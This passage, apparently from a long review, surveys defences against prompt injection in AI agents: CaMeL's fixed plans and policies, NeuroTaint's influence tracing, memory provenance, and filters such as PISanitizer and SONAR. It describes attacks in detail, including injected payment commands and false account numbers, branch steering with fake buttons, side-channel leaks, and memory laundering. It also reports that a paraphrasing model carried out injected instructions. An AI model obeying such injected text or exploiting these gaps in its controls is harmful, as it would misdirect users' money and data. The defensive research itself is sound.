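The table omits the attacked runs that never finished. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are wide, at more than 20 points either way for the runs without attacks. Still, turning on the policies reduced utility without attacks by about half with both models. Garby and colleagues also cite a result that, in the Slack setting, CaMeL completed 7 of 21 tasks with policies on.

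These results are hard to reconcile with 77%. An agent that completed 6 of the 16 banking tasks and 7 of the 21 Slack tasks could complete at most 73 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, or 75%, even if it completed every workspace and travel task. The 77% must therefore come from a run with a different model, looser policies or no policy checks. A company that expects to lose only seven points should first test CaMeL with the policies it intends to use.

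The policies stopped some attacks. With them off, 1 of 240 completed attack runs succeeded against GPT-5.2 and 4 of 382 against MiMo-v2.5. With them on, none of 588 succeeded. Fixing the plan provided most of the protection in this benchmark, and the policies caused most of the loss in utility. But nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks add commands. The policies would matter much more against an attacker who concentrated on supplying false values.

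CaMeL loses some utility even without policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates to others. With no policies on, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. This happened even though they had rewritten the tool descriptions to give the exact format of each tool's output. An ordinary agent can work out the format by looking at a result, but CaMeL's planning model has to write code to handle results it hasn't seen.

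Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences in *AutoDojo* and found that CaMeL was the most effective overall but lost the most utility on four of five models.

### When the next step depends on the content

Most utility failures in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues happened because the agent needed a step that the planning model hadn't included. If an invoice turns out to be in an attachment, for example, an ordinary agent can open the attachment, but CaMeL's program can do so only if the planning model wrote in that step beforehand.

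Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Paying a bill isn't one of them, since a model can predict from the request alone that it must read a file and send money. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL completed none of six such tasks, while DRIFT completed 17.8%.

Failing six tasks that require replanning lowers an AgentDojo score by only about six points. Li and colleagues built AgentDyn, by contrast, so that all 60 tasks require replanning. The agent must also follow some legitimate instructions from outside content, such as a prompt on a checkout page to log in first. CaMeL's utility dropped severely on AgentDyn. With CaMeL, an assistant that pays routine bills should lose much less utility than one that manages someone's whole inbox.

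Planning before seeing the data can also produce a wrong result without any obvious failure. On AssetOpsBench, one agent sometimes couldn't find data for the requested machine or date and returned data for a similar one. The agent that had requested the data carried on because its program had no step to check that the data matched the request. Similarly, the invoice program might fetch a payment reminder from a different supplier and pay that.

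A planner can prepare for some unknowns by writing branches in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planning model writes one complete program with branches for foreseeable situations, and the program chooses a branch by querying the isolated model about what is on the screen.

The attacker may then be able to influence the choice, for example by using a fake button to lead the agent into a branch that is in its plan but harmful in that situation. The paper calls this branch steering, and it is a form of implicit influence. The invoice assistant becomes vulnerable to it if the user tells it to pay immediately when the bill is urgent, because the program then contains both kinds of transfer.

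*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) adds a check on the requests an agent sends to websites and tools, so a wrong branch can do less damage. The system, COBRA, can tell apart different operations on the same website, but it can't yet constrain important values that never appear in a request or judge the meaning of free-form text. The paper also doesn't resolve how a planner that can't see the screen should recover from something unexpected.

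When a task requires a consequential action to depend on untrusted content, the CaMeL team proposes asking the user. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences, because nobody has a principled account of which ones an agent can do safely.

### Side channels and missing labels

A side channel reveals information indirectly, such as through an error or the time a step takes, rather than through the data an agent openly sends. Narisetty and colleagues report that the CaMeL team demonstrated two working side channels in its own system and concluded that CaMeL is vulnerable to such attacks. One used an indirect dependency between values, and the other an error the attacker could trigger. The team also discussed a timing channel, which its implementation mitigates.

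Garby and colleagues found more problems in the interpreter. When a program changes a variable only if a secret condition is true, CaMeL updates the variable's label only when the change happens. If the condition is false, the variable's unchanged value reveals that, but its label stays public. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s, and a system that tracks only the steps a program takes will miss it.

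They also found that inserting an untrusted value into longer text could make the result count as trusted. A policy that required trusted text would then accept words from the invoice. This is more worrying for an ordinary user, because programs routinely build messages and file names this way.

CaMeL can also leak data through its error handling. When a program fails, CaMeL prompts the planning model for a corrected one, and this retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on secret data, so each retry can reveal a little more of that data. CaMeL censors the error messages to limit the leak, but there is no formal guarantee that this is enough.

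An attacker can't write code into the plan, so they would probably have to wait for a user's request to produce a program in which the missing labels can be exploited. This makes large-scale attacks harder, but the guarantee is still weaker than it appears from the design.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative agent, Randori, in a small programming language for which they have machine-checked proofs that labels follow the data. Randori first runs its program on invented data and fixes any errors there, so real data can't influence the corrections. With its checks on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice CaMeL's rate with policies on.

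Part of that improvement comes from letting the planning model declare in advance that it will accept certain untrusted values. Without this permission, utility fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. The permission also weakens security. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, and in both, much as in the example of the invoice with the false account number, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced.

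### Who writes the policies

Someone has to decide what each tool may do with each kind of data, and keep those decisions up to date. The CaMeL team acknowledges this burden and says its system doesn't fully solve prompt injection. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. He hopes for good default settings and a clear interface.

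CaMeL, like FIDES, can ask the user to approve a call that a policy has refused. The CaMeL team warns of user fatigue from these requests. A looser policy produces fewer requests but lets more false values through.

CaMeLoT makes policies more useful by checking the program before it runs. It maps every order in which the program's steps could happen, then searches the map for violations using a tool called a model checker. If the checker finds one, CaMeLoT describes the problem to the planning model, which tries to repair the program. Under the rule against payments to untrusted recipients, CaMeLoT would reject the invoice program before the assistant had opened the email, and the planning model might then add the supplier lookup.

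Such rules can cover a whole run, for example by requiring an approval step before a dangerous action, whereas CaMeL's own policies apply to one tool call at a time. CaMeL's tracking is still needed alongside the check because some facts, such as who may read a particular email, are available only during the run. CaMeLoT also overestimates what a loop might do, so it may reject some safe programs.

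Another approach is to let a programming language enforce the policy. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the agent writes in Haskell, whose compiler can reject a program that puts an untrusted value where a trusted one belongs. The paper reports higher utility on AgentDojo than CaMeL's. But in the Slack setting, with comparable policies enabled, Garby and colleagues cite 8 of 21 tasks completed for this system and 7 for CaMeL, so a better language doesn't remove the loss of utility from a strict policy.

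Like FIDES, CaMeL doesn't protect the user from a false summary. An injection could make the isolated model report that the supplier has changed banks, and the user might then make the payment herself. Such attacks are explicitly outside CaMeL's goals.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which is a problem when the "user" is another agent. Suppose a coordinating agent reads the invoice and asks a separate payments agent to handle it, and both run CaMeL. The coordinator's interpreter labels the invoice as untrusted, but if the coordinator's program pastes the invoice text into the request, the payments agent receives that text as a trusted instruction and bases its plan on it.

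Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, demonstrated this failure with three agents running GPT-5.2. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents lacks control-flow integrity if at least one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a separate set of labelled values. The receiving agent's planning model sees the instruction but never the values, and the instruction can't contain anything derived from a tool's output.

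They tested both versions on an adaptation of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases for each model, again with no policies enabled. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Most of the reduction came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the benchmark's attacks rarely worked on the other three models even without a defence. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL reduced utility by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

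### Adoption by 2026

No widely used agent product is known to have adopted CaMeL. The security company Sophos wrote in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that no implementation was ready for production, and that none of the mainstream agent programs it listed, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI, had adopted this kind of design. That account was online by May 2026, so it doesn't cover later launches.

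Companies have tended to choose defences that leave the agent free to change its plan. ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*, which summarises an account Anthropic published in May 2026, lists isolated environments, limits on outgoing network traffic, system prompts and classifiers.

CaMeL is also hard to add to an existing agent because it needs its own interpreter, exact descriptions of every tool's output and policies for the particular setting. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) ran CaMeL's official code on AgentDyn but left CaMeL out of its comparison on another benchmark, because carrying over the interpreter and policies would have meant replacing the core of the defence.

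## How NeuroTaint looks for influence that labels do not show

FIDES and CaMeL check labels before allowing an action. An untrusted label on a payment means that an outsider's text could have influenced the payment, but does not show whether it did. Someone investigating why the assistant made an instant transfer needs to know which text, if any, led to that choice. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's logs after a run and tries to work out which untrusted sources influenced which actions.

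### Why exact tracking fails inside a model

A taint tracker can't follow a value through a language model as it can through ordinary code. *GIF* (2026), which proposes measuring how strongly one piece of text affects another, notes that any token in a prompt may weakly affect any later token. A tracker that tries to rule out all influence will therefore either taint almost everything or need too much computation to be practical.

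Looking for copied words can miss a document's influence. An agent may rewrite a sentence so thoroughly that none of the original wording survives. A document can also change the agent's decision without contributing any words to the result, as the remark about urgency does. And a note the agent saves may reappear days later in a session that has no record of where it came from.

### Three classes of flow

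NeuroTaint looks for three classes of flow, one of which is explicit flow, which the paper calls explicit content propagation. For example, an invoice includes a note that the supplier's office will close for the first week of August, and the assistant messages a colleague that the supplier is away until the 8th.

Implicit control influence includes cases where a source changes a call's arguments without the source's content appearing in them. For example, an assistant might read a forecast of rain and book an indoor room for the office party. The booking gives a room and a time but doesn't mention the weather.

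In asynchronous provenance reuse, the source and the action belong to different sessions, or the data passes through stored memory. For example, on Monday the assistant saves a note that a hotel has closed its car park. On Thursday, in a new conversation, it books the user a taxi to that hotel.

These classes overlap, although Cai and colleagues call them orthogonal. The taxi booking, for example, is both implicit and asynchronous. NeuroTaint allows for this by reporting a flow between sessions only if it also finds explicit or implicit evidence.

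### How NeuroTaint audits a run

The developer lists the agent's sources and sinks in a policy file and attaches NeuroTaint with a few lines of code. NeuroTaint records the user's prompts, the model's written reasoning, the tool calls and their results, and everything the agent reads from or writes to memory. It builds a provenance graph from these records. Each node is a step in the run, and each link carries a taint label, the type of evidence for the link and a confidence score.

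For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint uses the graph to find all the source text that could have reached it. It compares this text with the call's arguments in four stages:

1. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source's output when the agent fetched it. If the marker turns up in an argument, the agent copied it there.
2. It measures how much of the shorter text also appears, in the same order, in the longer one. The threshold is only 15%. Applied letter by letter, this would flag almost any short argument, so the software presumably does something stricter.
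3. It compares meanings, using a small model that turns each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual threshold is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, rising to 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
4. It splits the source into short chunks and compares each one separately, because one relevant sentence barely affects the score of a long web page.

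If all four comparisons fail, NeuroTaint uses a counterfactual test. It replaces one source with a neutral placeholder, such as a search result stating that nothing relevant was found, and checks whether the agent would still have made the same call. If not, NeuroTaint reports implicit influence.

In the invoice example, the account number in the payment call comes straight from the invoice, so the text comparison should succeed and NeuroTaint would never go on to the counterfactual test. The investigator would learn that the invoice supplied the account number, which is also true of every genuine payment, but not that the remark about urgency led to the instant transfer.

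### What removing a source can establish

For NeuroTaint's counterfactual test, the prompt in the paper gives a language model both versions of the history and has it predict whether the agent would still have made the call. The model also rates its confidence, but Cai and colleagues warn against treating that rating as a calibrated probability.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue for a stricter standard in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. To claim that something in an agent's history caused an action, an investigator should restore the agent to an earlier point, change only that part of the history and let the agent continue. In evaluating NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues ran each scenario five times and took a majority vote, which evens out some of the variation between runs. But they don't report checking the model's predictions against reruns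 with the history changed.

A single rerun wouldn't settle this either. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, the setting that should minimise randomness. Suppose the assistant chooses an instant transfer half the time, whatever the invoice says about urgency. If it chose an instant transfer in the original run, an investigator who removes the remark about urgency and reruns the assistant once has a 50% chance of seeing a scheduled transfer and wrongly concluding that the remark caused the original choice.

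Repeated runs help show whether the remark affects the assistant's choice. If the assistant chooses the instant transfer in 70 of 100 runs with the remark and 30 of 100 without it, the remark raises the rate by about 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27 to 53. That is good evidence that the remark has an effect, but it doesn't prove that the remark caused last Tuesday's transfer, because the assistant sometimes makes the same choice without it.

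The reruns also need to start from the right state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. They restored identical snapshots of 24 states and let each one continue. At a tool failure rate of 5%, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run, and at 20%, 20 did. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched each other, so comparing them would have missed the problem. The snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers restored that too, all 24 continuations matched the original run.

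NeuroTaint removes sources one at a time, so it can miss a cause when another source would have had the same effect. If the invoice and the covering email both describe the bill as urgent, removing either leaves the other in place, and the test may find that neither had any influence. Shah deals with joint causes by averaging each step's effect over many combinations of the other steps (the Shapley value). In an artificial example where a failure required two bad steps, this gave them nearly equal shares of the blame, 0.44 and 0.45. Shah validated the method only on artificial examples with known answers.

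A trusted source can hide the influence of an untrusted one in the same way. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, describe an agent that has to email a contract to Alice. The company directory gives her address, and an old note in the agent's memory gives a different one. Removing the note may change nothing while the directory result is available, but if the directory lookup fails, the note may determine who gets the contract.

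Liao and colleagues tested for this on 450 tasks by removing one piece of valid evidence at a time. In 2.4% of comparisons, the model was right with all the evidence, wrong once the valid piece was gone, and right again when they also removed the competing unauthorised evidence. They built the tasks as a stress test, so 2.4% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in real use.

### Influence without wrongdoing

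Even a perfect test of influence wouldn't identify attacks, because legitimate tool results are supposed to influence the agent. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent looks up the number with a banking tool. The tool's answer has to influence the transfer, but the user still chose Alice as the recipient.

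They built 24 matched cases in which the action stayed the same and only the source of one value changed, from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. They then scored each case by removing one source at a time and measuring the effect, which is the method behind the defence *CausalArmor* (2026). All 24 scores moved towards "attack". On average, this harmless change moved the score further than switching to an action the user hadn't authorised did.

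*AttriGuard* (2026) uses counterfactual attribution while the agent is running to decide whether to allow each tool call. In a test by Ahad and colleagues, it blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of matched unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate test on live tasks with conflicting outside text, it reduced the share of runs ending in the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% to 2.9%. The defence can therefore prevent harm, but a block is weak evidence that the user hadn't authorised the action.

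The user reviews each flow that NeuroTaint reports and decides whether it is harmful. For the invoice assistant, that could mean reviewing nearly every payment.

### Keeping labels in memory

When an agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint saves its taint labels with it. It also writes the provenance graph to disk at the end of a session and reloads it at the start of the next. If on Thursday the agent retrieves the note about the car park, the label from Monday comes back with it, and NeuroTaint can trace the taxi booking to the original web page.

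This is harder when the agent stores a summary it wrote itself. Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *MemLineage* that a digital signature on such a summary would correctly identify the agent as its author but give no information about the web page it was based on. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related failure, in which summarising removes an injection's suspicious wording and any sign of its source but keeps the part that triggers an action.

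MemLineage signs each memory and records which earlier memories influenced it, with a weight for each link. The untrusted label passes along links whose weight is above a threshold. Choosing the threshold is difficult because the links can weaken with each summary. In one of the simulations by Ouyang and Hou, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later one is 30% weaker. With a threshold of 0.3, the label would pass along the first four links but not the fifth, whose weight is about 0.22.

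Unlike NeuroTaint, MemLineage can block a sensitive action that traces back to an untrusted memory. In a scripted simulation with no live model, it stopped all three types of memory attack, while signatures alone stopped only one.

### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark, TaintBench, because they knew of no existing one that labelled flows from source to sink. It contains 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 open-source agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content is meant to reach or influence a sink. The other half are clean, although many still contain both a source and a sink.

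With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini running the agents, NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. That gives a precision of 0.921, a recall of 0.935 and an F1 score of 0.928. A baseline modelled on FIDES found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.522.

| Kind of flow | Scenarios | NeuroTaint found | Baseline found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, copied in whole or part | 60 | 60 | 45 |
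| Explicit, from a small part of a long source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Explicit, reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Explicit, from a trusted or unlabelled source | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Explicit, borderline similarity in meaning | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Implicit | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 187 | 108 |

Repeated rewording caused most of NeuroTaint's misses. Fourteen of its 16 false alarms came from clean scenarios where the action concerned the same topic as the source but didn't draw on it. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged every scenario in this group, but only two of the other 186 clean scenarios.

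The precision of 0.921 therefore depends on how rare those scenarios are in TaintBench. They make up 7% of the clean half, but much of what an office assistant does shares a topic with something it has just read. If such scenarios made up half of the clean ones and NeuroTaint's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 0.65.

NeuroTaint uses a much stricter similarity threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies", which the paper does not define. If these are the policies for the clean scenarios, the stricter threshold made false alarms less likely there. That advantage would not exist in real use, where nobody knows in advance which runs are clean.

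The paper refers to ablation results, which would show how performance changes when one part of the system is switched off, but it instead reports recall for each type of evidence with every part switched on. These results don't show how many of the 37 implicit flows NeuroTaint would have found without the counterfactual test. In the paper's main example of an implicit flow, a search result leads the agent to send data to an outside address. That address appears in both the search result and the tool call, so the text comparison should find it.

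NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.521 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the agents and to 0.547 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models stop some attacks before they reach a sink. The benchmark counts these scenarios as misses even though there may have been no flow to find, so the recall figures mix attacks the agents stopped with flows NeuroTaint failed to detect.

In another experiment, a language model reviewed the 203 flows that NeuroTaint had flagged and decided which to block as unsafe. Opus 4.6 blocked 179 of the 187 real flows and none of the 16 false alarms. But the reviewer's prompt included instructions to treat the benchmark's test markers as unsafe and topical overlap as a likely false alarm, and a reviewer might do worse without them.

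### How much the comparison with FIDES proves

The baseline flagged 54% of the scenarios with a flow and 53% of the clean ones, so its alerts barely distinguished the two on this benchmark. Flagging all 400 scenarios would have given a better F1 score, 0.667. The baseline raised no alerts on four of the frameworks, which suggests that it may not have been working properly there.

A low score at identifying influence is also only weak evidence of how well FIDES works as a defence, because Costa and colleagues designed its labels to be cautious. Suppose an agent reads a web page and then writes a report that the page did not influence. TaintBench counts an alert here as a false alarm, but FIDES would be working as intended if its policy allowed only trusted content in the report.

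The same caution lets FIDES stop an action without identifying its cause. Once the main model had read the invoice, a strict policy would block the instant transfer whether or not the remark about urgency had any effect. The baseline's score of 17 out of 40 on implicit flows is therefore a poor measure of how many of those actions FIDES could stop.

The baseline found only 5 of 30 flows between sessions because its labels disappeared when a session ended. Ouyang and Hou identify the same weakness in FIDES, whose labels don't persist when a model turns what it has read into a new memory.

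NeuroTaint and the baseline scored about the same on two established benchmarks. On the basic version of InjecAgent, which tests indirect prompt injection against agents with tools, NeuroTaint's F1 score was 0.994 and the baseline's was 0.993. On 79 injection-like cases from ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate the tools, both scored 0.760. These benchmarks label unsafe actions rather than flows, so they can't confirm that NeuroTaint is better at tracing influence. The evidence for that comes from TaintBench, which the same team built, though two team members reviewed all the scenario templates and the team finalised the labels before comparing the systems.

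In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues list NeuroTaint as a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and they advise extra caution about conclusions in this area.

Cai and colleagues exclude attacks hidden in images and attacks that disguise text with look-alike Unicode characters. Excluding images matters for an assistant that handles invoices, since many invoices arrive as scans.

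NeuroTaint also reports a flow only after the agent has acted, so it can't stop a payment. It adds an average of 0.25 seconds of processing for each unit of an agent's run, which is fast enough for routine testing. It could help a fuzzer recognise that an invoice has changed the agent's choice, a problem that AgentVigil and VeriGrey leave open. The tester would still have to confirm each finding with repeated runs.

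## How PISanitizer and similar filters remove injected instructions

A sanitiser cleans the invoice before the model reads it, whereas NeuroTaint acts at the other end of the run. If this always worked, an added command would never reach the assistant, so the assistant would need no labels or fixed plan to resist it.

The idea of prompt sanitisation comes from web security, where programmers have long cleaned users' input before giving it to a database. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite that practice as the inspiration for *PISanitizer*, but also explain why it is harder to apply to a language model.

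### Why SQL injection has a reliable fix

Suppose an accounts program searches a database for invoices from a supplier called O'Brien. The program builds a query in SQL, the standard database language, and puts the name between single quotation marks. The apostrophe in O'Brien closes the quotation early, so the database parses the rest of the name as part of the command. This normally causes an error, but an attacker can enter a name whose remaining text forms a working command.

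Escaping prevents this by marking the apostrophe as an ordinary character, usually by doubling it. A parameterised query is safer still. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder for the name, and the database parses the query before filling in the name, so nothing in the name can change the query's structure.

Both methods depend on SQL's grammar, which specifies exactly which characters end a piece of text and begin a command, so a programmer can handle all of them.

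English has no special characters that mark text as an instruction. An invoice that asks for payment within 30 days contains an imperative, but it is only stating normal terms. A sentence reporting that the supplier has changed banks gives no order, yet it can redirect a payment. Geng and colleagues conclude that a prompt sanitiser has to identify what the text is meant to do. A prompt also has no separate place for data, because the model receives the request and the invoice as one sequence. David C's warning for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is based on this difference.

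CaMeL comes closest to a parameterised query because it writes its program before it receives any outside values. A filter tries to remove injected instructions from the text without changing the agent's design.

### Normalising, detecting, locating and deleting

Products called filters may do any of four jobs. One is normalising, which removes invisible characters and converts look-alike letters to their usual forms, so that later checks process the same words as the model. Normalising does not assess meaning, so an injection in plain English passes through unchanged.

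Once a detector flags a document, the developer still faces an awkward choice about what to do with it. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, give the example of a system that discards a 50-page financial report because of one injected sentence. Discarding it would give an attacker who only wanted to keep the report from being read exactly that result.

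Locating means finding the injected words, and deleting means removing them without damaging the rest of the text. A filter can succeed at one step and fail at the next. For instance, it may correctly flag an invoice as containing an injection and then delete the wrong line.

### How PISanitizer finds instructions

PISanitizer gives the document to a small separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, and tells it to follow any instructions in the document, including injected ones, which most defences try to stop a model from following. It then deletes the words the model paid attention to.

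The risk is limited because the small model has no tools and PISanitizer lets it produce only one token. Geng and colleagues found that the attention used to produce this first token shows which words had the most influence.

A model of this kind has many layers, each with several attention heads, and every head gives each input token a weight. PISanitizer averages the weights over the heads in each layer and keeps the highest of the layer averages:

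s(k) = max over layers l of (1/H) × Σ a(k, l, h)

where a(k, l, h) is the weight that head h in layer l gives to token k, and H is the number of heads. Suppose a token averages 0.03 in one layer and 0.001 in the other 31. Its average over all layers is about 0.002, which looks unremarkable, but its score is 0.03. In the researchers' tests, a plain average over everything stopped about as many attacks but also removed more useful text.

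Injected instructions usually span several consecutive words, so PISanitizer next smooths the scores along the document and looks for peaks. It merges peaks less than 10 tokens apart into a group. If the highest score in the strongest group exceeds 0.01, it deletes the whole group. It then starts again on the remaining text, up to five times, in case the document contains several injections.

Asking the small model to follow the document's instructions is essential. When Geng and colleagues used the user's question instead, the model also attended to the passages that answered it. PISanitizer deleted some of those passages, and the score on clean documents fell from 0.59 to 0.42.

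The more strongly an injected instruction compels a model to follow it, the more attention it should attract and the more likely PISanitizer is to delete it. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that this works less well for instructions that a model follows without giving them much attention. In their main tests, the plainest attacks generally got through most often.

### Filters that read the text differently

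PromptArmor takes the most direct approach, using a language model to find and remove any injection. It needs little more than a prompt to set up and works with any model. However, the filtering model also reads the hostile text, so an attacker may be able to word that text to persuade the model to leave the injection in.

Datta and colleagues tested a related defence, in which a model paraphrases each document before the agent reads it. The defence seemed to work well, but the paraphrases showed that in 82.7% of cases the paraphrasing model had carried out the injected instruction itself. These cases counted as successes because the agent never received the instruction. They would be poor results if the paraphrasing model had tools.

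Their own system, SONAR, uses a model that can't follow instructions because it doesn't write anything. It is a natural language inference model, which reads two sentences and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. SONAR splits the document into sentences and compares each with the user's request in both directions. Let a be the probability that the request implies the sentence minus the probability that it contradicts it. Let c be the probability that the sentence contradicts the request. The sentence's suspicion score is

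q = z(c) + z(−a)

where z measures how many standard deviations a value lies above the average for that document. SONAR marks a sentence as suspicious if its q is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the document's average.

Comparing each sentence with its neighbours helps when all the scores are low. In a technical manual where most sentences have contradiction scores near 0.02, a score of 0.20 stands out, but a fixed cut-off of 0.50 would miss it. SONAR also marks any sentence that its model classes as a command, even one that fits the user's request.

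SONAR then adds to the marked sentences any adjacent ones that also fit the request poorly, and nearby ones that are closely tied in meaning to a marked sentence. This step matters because injections often include a sentence or two of supporting text. When Datta and colleagues deleted only the originally marked sentences, one type of attack succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the full system.

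If no sentence stands out, SONAR deletes the most suspicious one anyway. This guards against a well-hidden injection, but it also routinely removes a sentence from clean documents.

### Results on documents

Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer on six tasks from LongBench, a benchmark with inputs of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. The tasks include answering questions, summarising reports and completing code. They hid an instruction, usually to give a wrong answer, at a random place in each document. The table shows average attack success over the six tasks, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model under attack. In the "optimised attack", a program had searched for wording to which this model was especially vulnerable. The quality score is for HotpotQA, a question-answering task, with no attack.

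| Defence | Standard attack success | Optimised attack success | HotpotQA score, no attack | Seconds per task, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 94.7% | 0.59 | 9.6 |
| PISanitizer | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.59 | 10.1 |
| PromptArmor | 56.0% | 91.5% | 0.59 | 10.8 |
| PromptLocate | 1.3% | 3.2% | 0.46 | 761.2 |
| DataFilter | 21.2% | 19.5% | 0.48 | 15.9 |

PromptLocate uses a detector to search a document segment by segment. This method takes over 12 minutes on texts this long and removes a lot of harmless material. DataFilter is a model trained to filter out injections, mainly in shorter texts.

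PISanitizer did much better than either and added little delay, about 0.6 seconds per task on clean documents and between 2 and 3 seconds under attack. The delay is probably longer under attack because PISanitizer has to run again after each deletion. It also worked when a different model, such as GPT-4o or GPT-5, read the cleaned document, although many of the attacks failed against those models even without PISanitizer.

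On average, PISanitizer deleted 90% of the injected tokens, and 80% of the tokens it deleted were injected. The remaining fragments were rarely enough to make an attack work. The mistaken deletions harmed code more than prose. On the code task, the score was 0.42 without an attack and 0.37 after PISanitizer removed the standard injection.

The attack success rates reported for PISanitizer may be slightly too low. For the default attack, Geng and colleagues counted a success only if the model's output began with the attacker's answer. Datta and colleagues criticise this kind of rule because a model may do the user's task first and then obey the attacker. When they rescored SecAlign, a defence that retrains the model, and counted compliance anywhere in the output, they found attack success rates of 22% and 38%. But the scoring rule probably doesn't explain PISanitizer's results, because Geng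 and colleagues used a language model to judge two other kinds of injected task and attack success was still at most 1%.

Datta and colleagues tested SONAR on shorter texts. One of their benchmarks, BIPIA, places injections in emails, code, question-answering material and articles to summarise. The first four columns show attack success, and the last shows the average score for completing the user's task under attack.

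| Defence | Email | Code | Questions | Summaries | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 83.0% | 26.5% | 32.0% | 40% |
| SONAR | 2.0% | 15.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 61% |
| PromptArmor | 36.5% | 78.5% | 19.0% | 30.0% | 52% |
| DataFilter | 22.5% | 40.5% | 17.5% | 12.0% | 55% |
| Paraphrasing | 16.5% | 53.1% | 11.5% | 13.0% | 66% |

SONAR is clearly the strongest at blocking attacks, but it has trouble with code, which doesn't divide neatly into sentences. It was also faster than PromptArmor on AlpacaFarm, another of the benchmarks, taking 0.04 seconds on a clean input and about 0.3 seconds on the slowest type of attack, compared with PromptArmor's 0.13 and 0.35 seconds.

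Those AlpacaFarm inputs averaged only 2.2 sentences when clean. SONAR's work grows with the number of sentences, so a 50-page report would take much longer. The compulsory deletion also removes a large share of a short input, since losing one sentence out of two removes half the text. Even so, the share of user tasks completed fell by only about 4 percentage points on average. The scoring may partly explain this small drop, because it measured whether the model attempted the right task more than whether it got the facts right.

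The injected instructions in AlpacaFarm are also unusually easy to tell apart from the rest of the text, because they all ask the model to print the same word, which is unrelated to the user's request. A dishonest supplier would ask for something about payments, which would be harder to pick out.

PromptArmor does badly in both tables, but both sets of results come from researchers proposing a rival defence. Geng and colleagues couldn't find published code, so they wrote their own version using GPT-4o. Datta and colleagues timed a version that ran on a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. PromptArmor's filter is a prompt, so its performance depends on the model answering it, and these results are weak evidence of how well it would work with a better model.

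### Filtering only suspicious actions

Cleaning every document takes time and can damage harmless text. *CausalArmor* describes a system that waits until the agent proposes an action with serious consequences, such as sending a message or making a payment. It then estimates whether the user's request or some outside text influenced that action more, and calls a sanitiser only if the outside text did.

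NeuroTaint's counterfactual test works on a similar principle, but CausalArmor measures influence with probabilities. It has a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, calculate how likely the proposed tool call is with everything in the prompt, then again with one piece removed. The influence of a piece X on a call Y is

influence(X) = [log P(Y with everything) − log P(Y without X)] / (length of Y in tokens)

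Suppose an injection in the invoice leads the assistant to propose a 20-token tool call that forwards the user's mail. Removing the user's request lowers the call's log probability by only 1, because the user never asked for this, while removing the invoice lowers it by 30. Dividing by the call's length gives influence scores of 0.05 for the request and 1.5 for the invoice. CausalArmor would flag the invoice and have another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite it without the injected instruction. For stricter filtering, a developer can set a margin so that outside text triggers cleaning even when its influence is somewhat lower than the user's.

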